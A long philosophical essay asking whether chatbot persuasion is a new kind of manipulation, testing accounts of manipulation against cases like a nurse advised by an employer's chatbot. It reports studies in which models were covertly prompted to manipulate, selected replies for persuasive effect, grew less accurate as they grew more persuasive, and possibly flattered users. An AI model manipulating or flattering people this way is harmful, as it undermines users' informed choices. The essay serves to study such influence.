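# Is AI manipulation a new kind of persuasion? How far existing concepts of manipulation and consent cover it

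## The claim that AI persuasion is new, and the concepts it tests

Nearly everyone can recognise manipulation, but philosophers have found it hard to define. It lies somewhere between giving people reasons and coercing them, and calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism. Philosophers developed the concept with human manipulators in mind, such as false friends, salesmen, politicians and sometimes doctors. Chatbots now advise people about their health, money and marriages, and some writers doubt that the existing concept covers this kind of influence.

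Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, concludes that chatbot persuasion is "something we don't have words for yet" rather than advertising. Richard Lachman is a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, and the article appeared in May 2026 in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. It compares chatbots with billboards and used-car salesmen. We know that a billboard or a salesman is there to get our money, and we can walk away from either. With a chatbot we may have neither protection. The pitch can be invisible, can play on one particular person's fears and vanities, and can come in a voice like a trusted friend's. Nobody else sees the conversation, so no watchdog can object to it.

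The article's main example is a nurse who has talked through an employer's AI platform about sleeping badly, burning out and running short of money after a divorce. The hospital is now short-staffed and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate calculated by licensed software. The nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. The platform already has a record of the nurse's exhaustion and unpaid bills, which in effect includes the argument most likely to work. Lachman asks whom the chatbot is working for at that moment.

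Lachman does not say what the chatbot answers, and whether we already have a word for what it does depends on that answer. If it sets out the pay, the hours and the risks of nursing while exhausted, and leaves the choice to the nurse, that is ordinary advice. If it says that no more shifts will come up this month when the hospital's own schedule shows plenty, that is a lie. A reply is harder to classify if every sentence is true but it dwells on the bills, because money will move this nurse, and leaves out the exhaustion. It is harder still if nobody chose that emphasis, and the system may have picked it up because other people had responded well to similar replies. If we do lack words for something, it is probably for these last two cases.

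Another of Lachman's examples does include the text. A chatbot remarks that the user has averaged only 5.4 hours of sleep, attributes this to stress in the relationship, mentions a new medication that insurance would cover for a $15 contribution, and offers an appointment in a gap in tomorrow's schedule. Lachman comments that this might feel like advice from a thoughtful friend, or as if a manipulative stranger had read your diary. Because the words are the same either way, the user would have to know something about what produced them to tell which it is.

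### What lies behind a chatbot's reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. The operator, the company or other body that deploys the chatbot, usually gives the model instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The system prompt can set a tone, a topic or a goal, and the user does not ordinarily see it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants. Some participants read information cards. The others discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with a model whose system prompt gave it the covert goal of arguing for one side. One version of the prompt also instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques, while another instructed it not to invent misinformation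 or deceive anyone. In the nurse's case, the hospital or its supplier could write "encourage staff to accept open shifts" into the system prompt.

Much of a model's manner comes from its training, before any operator gives it instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence on AI risks to inform governments, describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers or say which they prefer. Their judgements serve as a reward, and training adjusts the model towards answers that earn more of it. The reward tracks approval, and people can approve of an answer because it is right or because it pleased them. Bengio and colleagues warn that the method may reward models for manipulating users, which could happen without anyone intending it.

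Within one conversation, a chatbot's memory consists of the earlier messages, which the model can use when it replies. Across conversations, the chatbot's software can store old chats, or notes on them, and give the model the relevant pieces again. Usually the model itself stays the same during a chat and only the text it receives changes, although Lachman writes that chatbots learn from each interaction and refine their manipulation in real time. The nurse might not notice the difference. Even a little text can be revealing. An article on chatbot advertising at Stuff, a South African technology site, points out that a request for quick weeknight recipes could mark someone as a working parent. The chatbot didn't need to infer such details about the nurse, who had told it everything.

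### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes, wants or does, whether or not it gives good reasons. A soft drink billboard and a doctor's explanation of a test result are both persuasion.

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates two narrower terms, rational persuasion and coercion, by imagining two men who each want Valerie to hand over money. Neither is trying to manipulate her. Rick, a charity worker, points out what he takes to be her moral reasons for helping people in need. This is rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons that the person can assess and that the persuader takes to be good ones. Cody says "your money or your life". This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threats or force that leave no reasonable alternative.

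Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Todd adapts an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road earns a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk, so he sends drivers there when they ask the way to Pinsk. The man clearly deceives the drivers, but Todd doubts that he manipulates them, perhaps because the trick relies on people's general habit of trusting directions and requires no special knowledge of the driver. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Telling every nurse the same lie about next month's shifts would therefore count as manipulation for them, but perhaps only as a lie for Todd.

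Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but each account defines it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts from everyday cases. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing and she plans to do another. His reasons have failed to persuade her, and he won't use force. He can still make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his option, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk. All of these could reasonably be called manipulation, but they differ in important ways, such as whether Tonya can detect them. She would almost certainly notice the nagging but may never spot the exaggeration.

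Not all influence that falls between rational argument and threat is manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer no real argument and makes no threat, but it does not look like manipulation either, as Klenk (2024) notes in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Todd discusses the similar case of wearing cologne on a date and offers two explanations of why we accept it: it needs no special knowledge of the other person's psychology, and people who go on dates know that others do such things. Todd thinks the first explanation may also show why much advertising, even when it is morally dubious, seems to fall short of manipulation, since marketers mostly exploit general facts about groups of people.

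That suggestion is a problem for the claim that we lack words for AI persuasion. A chatbot that has records of the nurse's debts and sleepless nights has the special knowledge that a billboard lacks. If Todd is right, the chatbot is a better candidate for the word "manipulation" than the billboard is.

Bengio and colleagues offer a shorter definition, on which manipulation changes someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve some goal "without their full awareness or understanding". They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and they concede that researchers disagree about where the boundary is. The definition is workable, but it fits some cases poorly. Few patients fully understand why their doctor recommends one drug over another, but a good doctor isn't manipulating them by recommending it. Tonya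 may understand Irving's nagging perfectly, in which case the definition doesn't count it as manipulation. The same report also discusses *unintended* manipulative effects, for instance from companion chatbots that developers have tuned to keep people talking. These fit the definition only if the "goal" can be something like a company's wish for engagement, even when nobody plans to manipulate anyone.

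Other AI research defines manipulation slightly differently. *CogManip* (2026), a test of fifteen manipulation strategies in chatbot conversations, makes covertness part of the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes the exploitation of vulnerabilities central and says only that manipulation often works covertly. It also leaves open how such influence shows up when the manipulator is an AI system. Klenk compares conceptions of manipulation to searchlights because researchers who think of it as hidden influence will look at quite different things from those who think of it as social pressure, and each group may overlook what the other finds. For example, a team that looks only for hidden influence could pass a chatbot that openly badgers the nurse for an hour.

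### Which influences count, and which are wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. The identification question is which influences count as manipulation, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her guilt to find it. Most people would say he manipulates her, and most would also think him justified, so identifying an influence as manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

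The answers constrain each other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and then says that manipulation is always wrong, must also say that it is wrong to wear cologne to attract someone. Akbulut and colleagues tie the two questions together from the start by using "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. That simplification is sensible for a safety test, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot that plays on the nurse's fears to get the nurse to *rest* has done anything wrong.

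Lachman's article raises both questions without separating them. The remark about missing words concerns identification. Lachman also makes a claim about evaluation, that the same techniques can help people or exploit them depending on who runs the system, what they are after and whether anyone has meaningfully consented. One could accept that claim and still think that "manipulation" adequately describes what the nurse's chatbot does. Even if the chatbot does not manipulate, the hospital could still be in the wrong for underpaying tired staff or for using confidences about a divorce commercially.

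### What "new" could mean

The most modest claim of novelty is that chatbots produce more of a familiar kind of influence, sending more messages to more people at lower cost, and perhaps with greater effect. Klenk comes close to this claim when he writes that generative AI "aggravates" existing worries about online manipulation. The figures Lachman quotes on the persuasiveness of personalised AI messages, whatever their merits, bear most directly on this claim. A large increase in quantity can matter enormously and still be covered by existing concepts.

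A stronger claim is that the kind of influence is familiar but the conditions are new. Shakespeare's Iago knows what Othello fears, conceals what he wants and passes for a loyal friend, and the philosophical literature treats him as a standard example of a manipulator. So the combination that worries Lachman, intimate knowledge with a hidden motive and a friendly voice, is at least four centuries old. Unlike Iago, however, an AI system can influence a million people at once, draw on a written record of each one's troubles, and act on a company's instructions. Privacy is another new condition, as Lachman points out. Societies have relied on public outcry and the press to expose dishonest campaigns, and both are less likely to detect a message written for a single reader. If only these conditions are new, the existing concept of manipulation still applies, but the laws and habits that developed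 around more public persuaders need repair.

A still stronger claim, which would vindicate Lachman's phrase about missing words, is that existing accounts of manipulation misclassify what chatbots do or miss it altogether. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster et al. (2023) name three problems of this kind. A conceptual gap occurs when we lack the concepts to describe or judge a new technology. An overlap occurs when several existing concepts seem to apply and we can't tell which suits it best. A misalignment occurs when an old concept seems to fit but, on reflection, using it does not express the values we would want it to.

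Lachman asserts a gap, but the nurse's case looks at least as much like an overlap, since the chatbot resembles an adviser, a reference book, an advertisement and a representative of management, and we expect different things of each. It could also be a misalignment, if "I just asked the computer" comes naturally to the nurse and obscures the employer's part in the answer. Hopster et al. warn that one person's gap may be another person's overlap. Lachman also uses the word "manipulation" throughout the article for what we supposedly have no words to describe, which is some evidence against a gap. Even a real disturbance may leave the concept unchanged. *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* raises the possibility that a technology changes only how we apply an existing concept, in which case AI manipulation would be an old kind of influence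 under new conditions.

The sections that follow test each account of manipulation against the strongest claim, that the account misclassifies or misses what chatbots do. To support that claim, a case must involve an influence that the account classifies correctly when a person exerts it, but misclassifies or can't classify when a chatbot does. Nagging by a chatbot doesn't meet this test for a definition that requires hidden influence, because the definition has the same trouble with a teenager who nags for a phone. The nurse's case might meet it in the version where nobody chose to dwell on the bills. If a hospital manager gave the same selective reply, it would be a deliberate attempt to influence the nurse, and an account that requires an intention to manipulate would classify it as manipulation. Under the same account, the chatbot's reply may not count as manipulation.

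## Influence that is hidden or goes around reasoning

Rational persuasion works through a person's own judgement, so many philosophers have looked for manipulation in influence that avoids or damages that judgement. The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses deliberation entirely. Later accounts call an influence manipulative if the target doesn't notice it, if it impairs how the target decides, or if it makes the target respond less well to reasons. Chatbots are a difficult case for all these accounts, because language models persuade people best when they supply many facts, as a rational persuader would.

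### Getting round deliberation

If a cinema flashed "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then bought more Coke, most of us would call it manipulation, because the message would have caused the purchases without any input from the buyers' deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work like this. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as films portray them, would also bypass deliberation. The philosopher Eric Cave adds appeals to unconscious motives, although he doesn't claim that all manipulation works that way. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, mentions recruiters who brainwash child soldiers and implant values in them, somehow bypassing their capacity to decide for themselves.

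If manipulation has to bypass deliberation as completely as this, very little counts as manipulation. Tonya thinks about Irving's nagging and exaggerations before she gives in to them. Othello deliberates at length, and Iago depends on his doing so. A chatbot's reply has no effect until the user has read it, so hardly anything a chatbot writes would count. The account leads to much the same conclusion about chatbots as about human speakers, and that conclusion is often wrong in both cases.

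"Bypassing reason" can also mean something looser. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022), a survey of the field, describes several senses distinguished by the philosopher Moti Gorin. An influence might create a state of mind in which someone's reason can't work properly, or it might simply prevent their reason from working. We can judge their reasoning narrowly, by what they could make of the information and beliefs they had, or broadly, by the reasons there actually were. A charming suitor who keeps you from noticing good reasons to say no has bypassed your reason in this looser sense, even if you thought about the proposal for a week.

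Gorin also has a counterexample to the looser version of the view. A politician who doesn't care about the environment at all learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Gorin thinks that she manipulates the voters, yet they have done nothing irrational, since it is reasonable to accept a good argument for a true conclusion. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) recounts a version in which she keeps her promises because she wants a second term. The voters are wrong only about her values and intentions. Some readers will doubt that she manipulates anyone, but if she does, manipulation can work through good reasoning.

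### Influence the target doesn't notice

A more careful proposal is that manipulation escapes a person's *conscious* reasoning because the person doesn't notice it. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981, in which the target lacks knowledge or understanding of how the influence works. In the best-known version, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines manipulation as "hidden influence", which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Because of the second condition, a billboard doesn't count as hidden even if a driver absorbs its message without paying attention, since one look would reveal it.

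This account covers the framing of choices well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. The patients hear the wording but don't notice its effect on them. Defenders of such framing sometimes reply that the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that an influence can be wrong even when some influence of that kind is inevitable. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention some facts before others, but its choice of order can still be manipulative.

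Another attraction of the hidden-influence view is that it separates manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, which both happen in the open. A robber needs you to see the gun, and someone arguing with you needs you to see the argument, but Iago's plan would fail if Othello understood it. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, the view also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they can't detect.

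The view that manipulation must be hidden doesn't easily account for manipulation that everybody can see, such as a teenager's nagging. The philosopher Anne Barnhill observes that we can be fully aware that someone is making us feel guilty, and still feel guilty and do what they want. Jongepier and Klenk add that people complain about manipulative adverts that follow them around the internet after they have watched one documentary about camping. They argue that if manipulation had to be hidden, anyone who noticed it and complained would be misusing the word, and these people plainly aren't.

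Defenders could reply that open guilt trips and pressure are really mild coercion. But Tonya can refuse Irving and put up with feeling bad, which is usually a reasonable alternative, so this stretches the meaning of "coercion" a long way. They could require only that the manipulator *tries* to hide the influence, but the teenager doesn't try to. They could also distinguish kinds of awareness, since someone may know in the abstract that an app is working on them but lose sight of it once they are absorbed. That seems realistic, and it may apply to a long chat as much as to a news feed. But it makes it harder to say when an influence is hidden, because the same person can be aware of it and then unaware of it an hour later. Other writers say it is the manipulator's purpose that must be hidden, and Klenk drops the hiddenness requirement altogether.

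Whether the influence is hidden in the case of the nurse, whose chatbot dwells on unpaid bills and leaves out exhaustion, depends on what counts as the influence. The nurse can read the whole reply and, having told the chatbot about the exhaustion, could fairly easily notice the omission and ask about the risks of working tired. But the nurse couldn't easily discover how the system came to favour this reply. The influence is therefore open, or nearly so, if it consists only of the words, but hidden if it includes the process that selected them. A colleague's selective advice raises the same problem, although the nurse would probably know more about the colleague's reasons.

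### Making people reason worse

Joseph Raz describes manipulation without mentioning concealment. He says coercion interferes with a person's options, but manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits Irving's guilt trip. Tonya still has all her options and can see what he is doing, but guilt now has a weight in her decision that it shouldn't have.

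How we apply the formula depends on what counts as perverting a decision. Bringing in something non-rational doesn't seem to be enough. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing they didn't know and work entirely through disgust, but few people would call it manipulative. Appeals to the Golden Rule also often rely more on feelings than on facts, since they ask us to imagine how an action would feel to the person affected. Disgust at lung disease may well be a rational response, but then we have to say which emotional appeals are rational, and this is close to the question that the formula was supposed to answer.

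Several philosophers have therefore shifted their focus from the kind of influence to its effect on deliberation. Jason Hanna proposes that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that change the target's deliberation for the worse. This definition correctly excludes the photograph on the cigarette packet, since a smoker who has always known the risk but never quite taken it in may deliberate better after seeing it. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. His definition can therefore cover his example of the politician, whose arguments presumably don't track reasons because they follow the polls. If the voters had cared about cheap petrol, she would have argued for that instead.

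Renzo gives the fullest explanation of how manipulation and reason are connected. A manipulator needs the target's reasoning to keep working. Getting someone drunk or hitting them on the head can stop them acting on their reasons, but it isn't manipulation, because it simply disables them. Tom Sawyer, by contrast, pretends to enjoy painting Aunt Polly's fence, and his friends decide for themselves that they would like to paint it too. In Renzo's main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb among innocent people, though there is no bomb. Bianca weighs the evidence, concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint, and sets out to do it. Trying harder to do what she has reason to do only leads her further astray.

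Renzo describes this as a gap between apparent reasons and actual ones. Al creates reasons that look good to Bianca but that he knows conflict with the reasons she really has. The gap can lead a person to do something they have reason not to do. It can also lead them to do the right thing for the wrong reason, as when you get a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy only because the boss will be impressed. The second case is useful because it covers well-meant manipulation. If Irving invents a rumour to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner, she makes the right choice, but on Renzo's account he has still manipulated her.

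The gap must also be intentional. If Desdemona's maid had accidentally left the handkerchief in Cassio's room, Othello would have drawn the same false conclusion, but nobody would have manipulated him. Renzo imagines two similar variations on the bomb story. In one, an optical illusion misleads Bianca. In the other, Al reasonably believes there is a bomb and persuades her in good faith. Renzo grants that Bianca exercises her own agency just as fully when Al deceives her as when the illusion misleads her. In his view, the difference is that Al wrongs her by manipulating her, and so owes it to her to bear the costs.

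These accounts must specify *which* reasons manipulation makes us respond to badly. Bianca reasons faultlessly from the evidence she has, so her reasoning meets Gorin's narrow standard but fails his broad one disastrously. Renzo measures her choice against her actual reasons, which gives the intuitive answer in this story. Choosing a baseline is a related difficulty. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts overlook how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. If we compare a tired voter with a perfect reasoner, the voter will seem to reason badly under almost any ordinary influence. It seems fairer to ask whether the voter now reasons worse than before.

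### A chatbot that argues with facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion had a result that fits none of these accounts perfectly. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to the leading systems of spring 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular stance, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two rounds and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

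The conversations had a moderate effect on opinion. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with the control group, and the second most persuasive, GPT-4.5, moved it by 10.5. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed 200-word message it had written, and about two fifths of the effect of its conversations remained a month later.

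Hackenburg and colleagues then examined what made some models more persuasive than others. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Post-training, which developers do after this initial training, could matter more. The newer of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which seem to be the same size and differ only in post-training, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.

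The researchers also tried post-training aimed purely at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two openly available models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Training those models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing. For the leading commercial models, picking replies by predicted effect added only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts varied less.

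The models' instructions also made a difference. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", a technique from door-to-door campaigning. One prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and another told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The prompt for facts was the most effective, with 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. These results are a little surprising if one expects AI to persuade people by going around their reasoning.

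Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only eight strategies (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Across all study conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' own impressions of how much they had learned showed the same pattern.

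A model with web search rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate, meaning that they scored above 50 on a 100-point scale. Its ratings agreed closely with those of human fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy generally fell as persuasion rose. When prompted for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one.

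The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move the average participant by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. Such a conversation would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

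The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a rather weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in a broader analysis that accounted for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that having more inaccurate ones helped. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims.

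### Bypassed, overloaded or respected?

A participant in such a conversation reads many claims about, say, a housing policy and ends up favouring it more. Nothing has literally bypassed their deliberation, since they read claims about the policy itself, and they may well feel better informed. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation, this isn't manipulation, and neither is a campaigner reciting the same claims on the doorstep.

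The hidden-influence view applies less clearly here. Participants can see the claims but not which ones are false. They could look up one or two, but they couldn't easily check 25 in nine minutes. Still, not knowing that a claim is false is different from not knowing that it influenced you. The view would apply more clearly if people were responding to the number of claims, treating a long list as a sign of a strong case without realising it. That influence would be hidden even if every claim were true. Ware's version would probably cover it, since the participant doesn't understand how the influence works, but it would also cover the influence of many lawyers and parents.

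For accounts based on reasons, it matters whether participants were weighing the claims or just counting them. More evidence *should* persuade us more, so the finding that dense information persuades is what we would expect if people were responding well, but also if the volume of claims overwhelmed them and they gave in. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't set out to separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by adding claims that are true but barely relevant. These should have little effect on people who weigh the evidence, but about the same effect as relevant claims on people who only count.

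It is reasonable to give some weight to a source that is right about four times in five, roughly the average, but less reasonable to give the same weight to GPT-4.5, which was right 56% of the time. The participants had no obvious way of knowing which sort of source they had, and by Gorin's narrow standard they may have done nothing wrong. By the broad standard, some of them were responding to reasons that didn't exist. Others, or even the same people, were responding to true and relevant facts that they hadn't known. Hanna would want to know whether their deliberation got worse overall, which a shift on an agreement scale doesn't measure.

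Mitchell and Douglas have a stricter test. In their account, A rationally persuades B if A brings B to adopt an attitude only by giving B reasons for it, B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. They take a reason to be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so telling someone that poison is water doesn't give them a reason to drink it. A conversation in which a third of the claims are false fails this test because it doesn't proceed only by giving reasons. It could still be rational persuasion, since Mitchell and Douglas offer their conditions as sufficient and leave open whether they are also necessary, but it isn't a clear case.

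Without the false claims, the conversation might count as rational persuasion, which seems too generous if the listener can't cope with what is left. Marin (2024) makes this objection in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, using the example of someone who looks for advice on healthy eating online and finds persuasive reasons on both sides. The reader can't judge which reasons are stronger, so they choose a side because of something minor, such as which one they read first. This still meets Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion, because the reader adopted a view on the basis of reasons. Mitchell and Douglas might not be troubled by that, since their main thesis is that rational persuasion can itself be wrong, and a reply that overwhelms someone with true statements could be a good example.

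"Overload" therefore seems to describe the worrying conversations better than "bypass" does, and "respect" is a fair description of the better ones. The published figures don't show how many conversations were of each kind. For most of the accounts, it makes no difference whether the speaker is a machine. A human campaigner who could recite many statistics but not reliably source them could overload a listener in the same way, though more slowly, and would raise the same doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can generate so much information almost instantly. That would be a difference in quantity, though possibly a very large one.

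Using a machine makes a more interesting difference to accounts that require intention, such as Hanna's, Gorin's and Renzo's. When the researchers told a model to make things up, somebody intended the participants to believe falsehoods. On Renzo's account, that is straightforward manipulation if it leads them to act against their reasons, or for the wrong ones. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, nobody asked for falsehoods, but it produced them at nearly the same rate and was about as persuasive. The second group of participants resembles the Bianca whom an optical illusion misleads, except that the false claims resulted from someone's effort to persuade. The model also differs from the honest informant in Renzo's other story, who believes what he says and has reasonable grounds for it.

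The training that picked replies by their predicted effect is an even better example. It led the openly available models to make about one more claim per conversation and made their claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate, although the researchers had selected only for persuasion. This resembles the version of the nurse's case in which nobody chose to dwell on the bills, and it raises the same doubt about whether influence can be manipulation if nobody intended it. The idea that manipulation makes the listener reason worse applies whether or not anyone intended the effect.

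Gorin's account may also apply when everything the model says is true. The researchers fixed the model's stance before the conversation began, and it would presumably have argued the opposite if instructed to, so its conclusion didn't track reasons any more than the politician's did. Barristers also argue for whichever side hires them, and we don't usually say that they manipulate the jury, which may suggest that this reasoning covers too much. But the jury knows that a barrister is hired to argue one side, and it hears from the other side's barrister too.

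### A standard taken from citizens' assemblies

One could compare the results of the influence with those of a process that most people accept, rather than classify the influence itself. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polling as its standard, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then ask for their views again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept this as a fair way of changing minds without agreeing in advance which way minds ought to change. Participants also learn something, and those who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

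The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals dealt with voting, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and the behaviour of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed their policy topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Unlike the models in the British experiments, these were not instructed to persuade anybody.

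Where deliberation in the polls had raised average support for a proposal, talking to a chatbot tended to raise it too. This association was statistically significant for the questions on American politics and for those on chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issue seems to have caused the shift. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

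Deliberation in the polls had brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After talking to a chatbot, people's opinions were slightly more spread out, although the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance, and the gap between the parties hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more than a human opponent would, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the average shift is a poor measure of the problem, because flattery that pushes people on each side a little further in their own direction can leave the average unchanged.

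Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a fair procedure. But it measures an outcome of the chatbot's influence, the change in people's opinions. Jongepier and Klenk's warning against defining manipulation by its end state applies here, since people can reach the same state in many ways. A chatbot could win support for a proposal with invented statistics and still score well, as long as the citizens in the poll had moved in the same direction. Its users would then hold for bad reasons a view they might well have reached through good ones, which is the second failure Renzo describes. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results don't show similar mechanisms, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

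They also acknowledge that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, that the ideal behind deliberative polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and that old polls go out of date. A chatbot might also do better than a poll by supplying a fact the citizens never heard, and the resulting mismatch would count against it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to look at the conversations themselves. Knowing what to look for in them requires some account of manipulation.

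## Influence through mistakes, bad reasons and pressure

Someone checking a chatbot's conversations for manipulation could start with mistakes that the chatbot encouraged. Iago makes Othello believe something false and feel unjustified jealousy, and Irving's exaggerations lead Tonya to overrate his plan. Philosophers who take such cases as typical treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Deceivers trick people into faulty beliefs, and on this view manipulators may also trick them into faulty emotions, desires or reasons. Other philosophers start from nagging and emotional blackmail. They describe manipulation as pressure, because Tonya could give in to either without being wrong about anything.

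### Bad reasons and faulty states of mind

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. This description covers more than lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions cigarette advertising that associates the vitality of the Marlboro man with a product that causes lung cancer. Such an advert presents the cowboy's vigour as if it were a reason to smoke, and it need not contain any false claim about the cigarettes.

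Mills's definition applies only where somebody offers a reason. In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill objects that manipulators don't always offer one. Barnhill's example is a seller who bakes cookies before a house viewing because buyers are more likely to make an offer on a house that smells of baking. The seller hasn't given the buyers an argument, but Barnhill thinks this is manipulation.

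Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives a broader account that can include the cookies. Noggle collects very varied cases, including the story that B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. He proposes that all manipulative action tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. In his account, we should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. Our desires should follow our judgement of what we have most reason to do, and our emotions should draw our attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

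A chatbot could therefore manipulate the nurse without saying anything false. It could keep the nurse thinking about unpaid bills when exhaustion is at least as relevant to a decision about extra shifts, so that the nurse's attention falls short of the ideal. Noggle also uses this ideal to explain which emotional appeals are acceptable. He imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the listener finally gives their suffering its proper weight. The description works more through sadness than argument, but it moves the listener towards the ideal, and Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling".

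Barnhill agrees with most of this and tests it on pairs of similar cases. One pair involves a father and his daughter. In the first case, he thinks her holiday in Brazil is a waste of money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In the second, she has embezzled money from her employer, and he makes her feel guilty until she returns it. He uses guilt just as persistently in both, but Barnhill considers only the first case manipulation, because the guilt is excessive only there. Similarly, a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window isn't manipulating passers-by, because a nice smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

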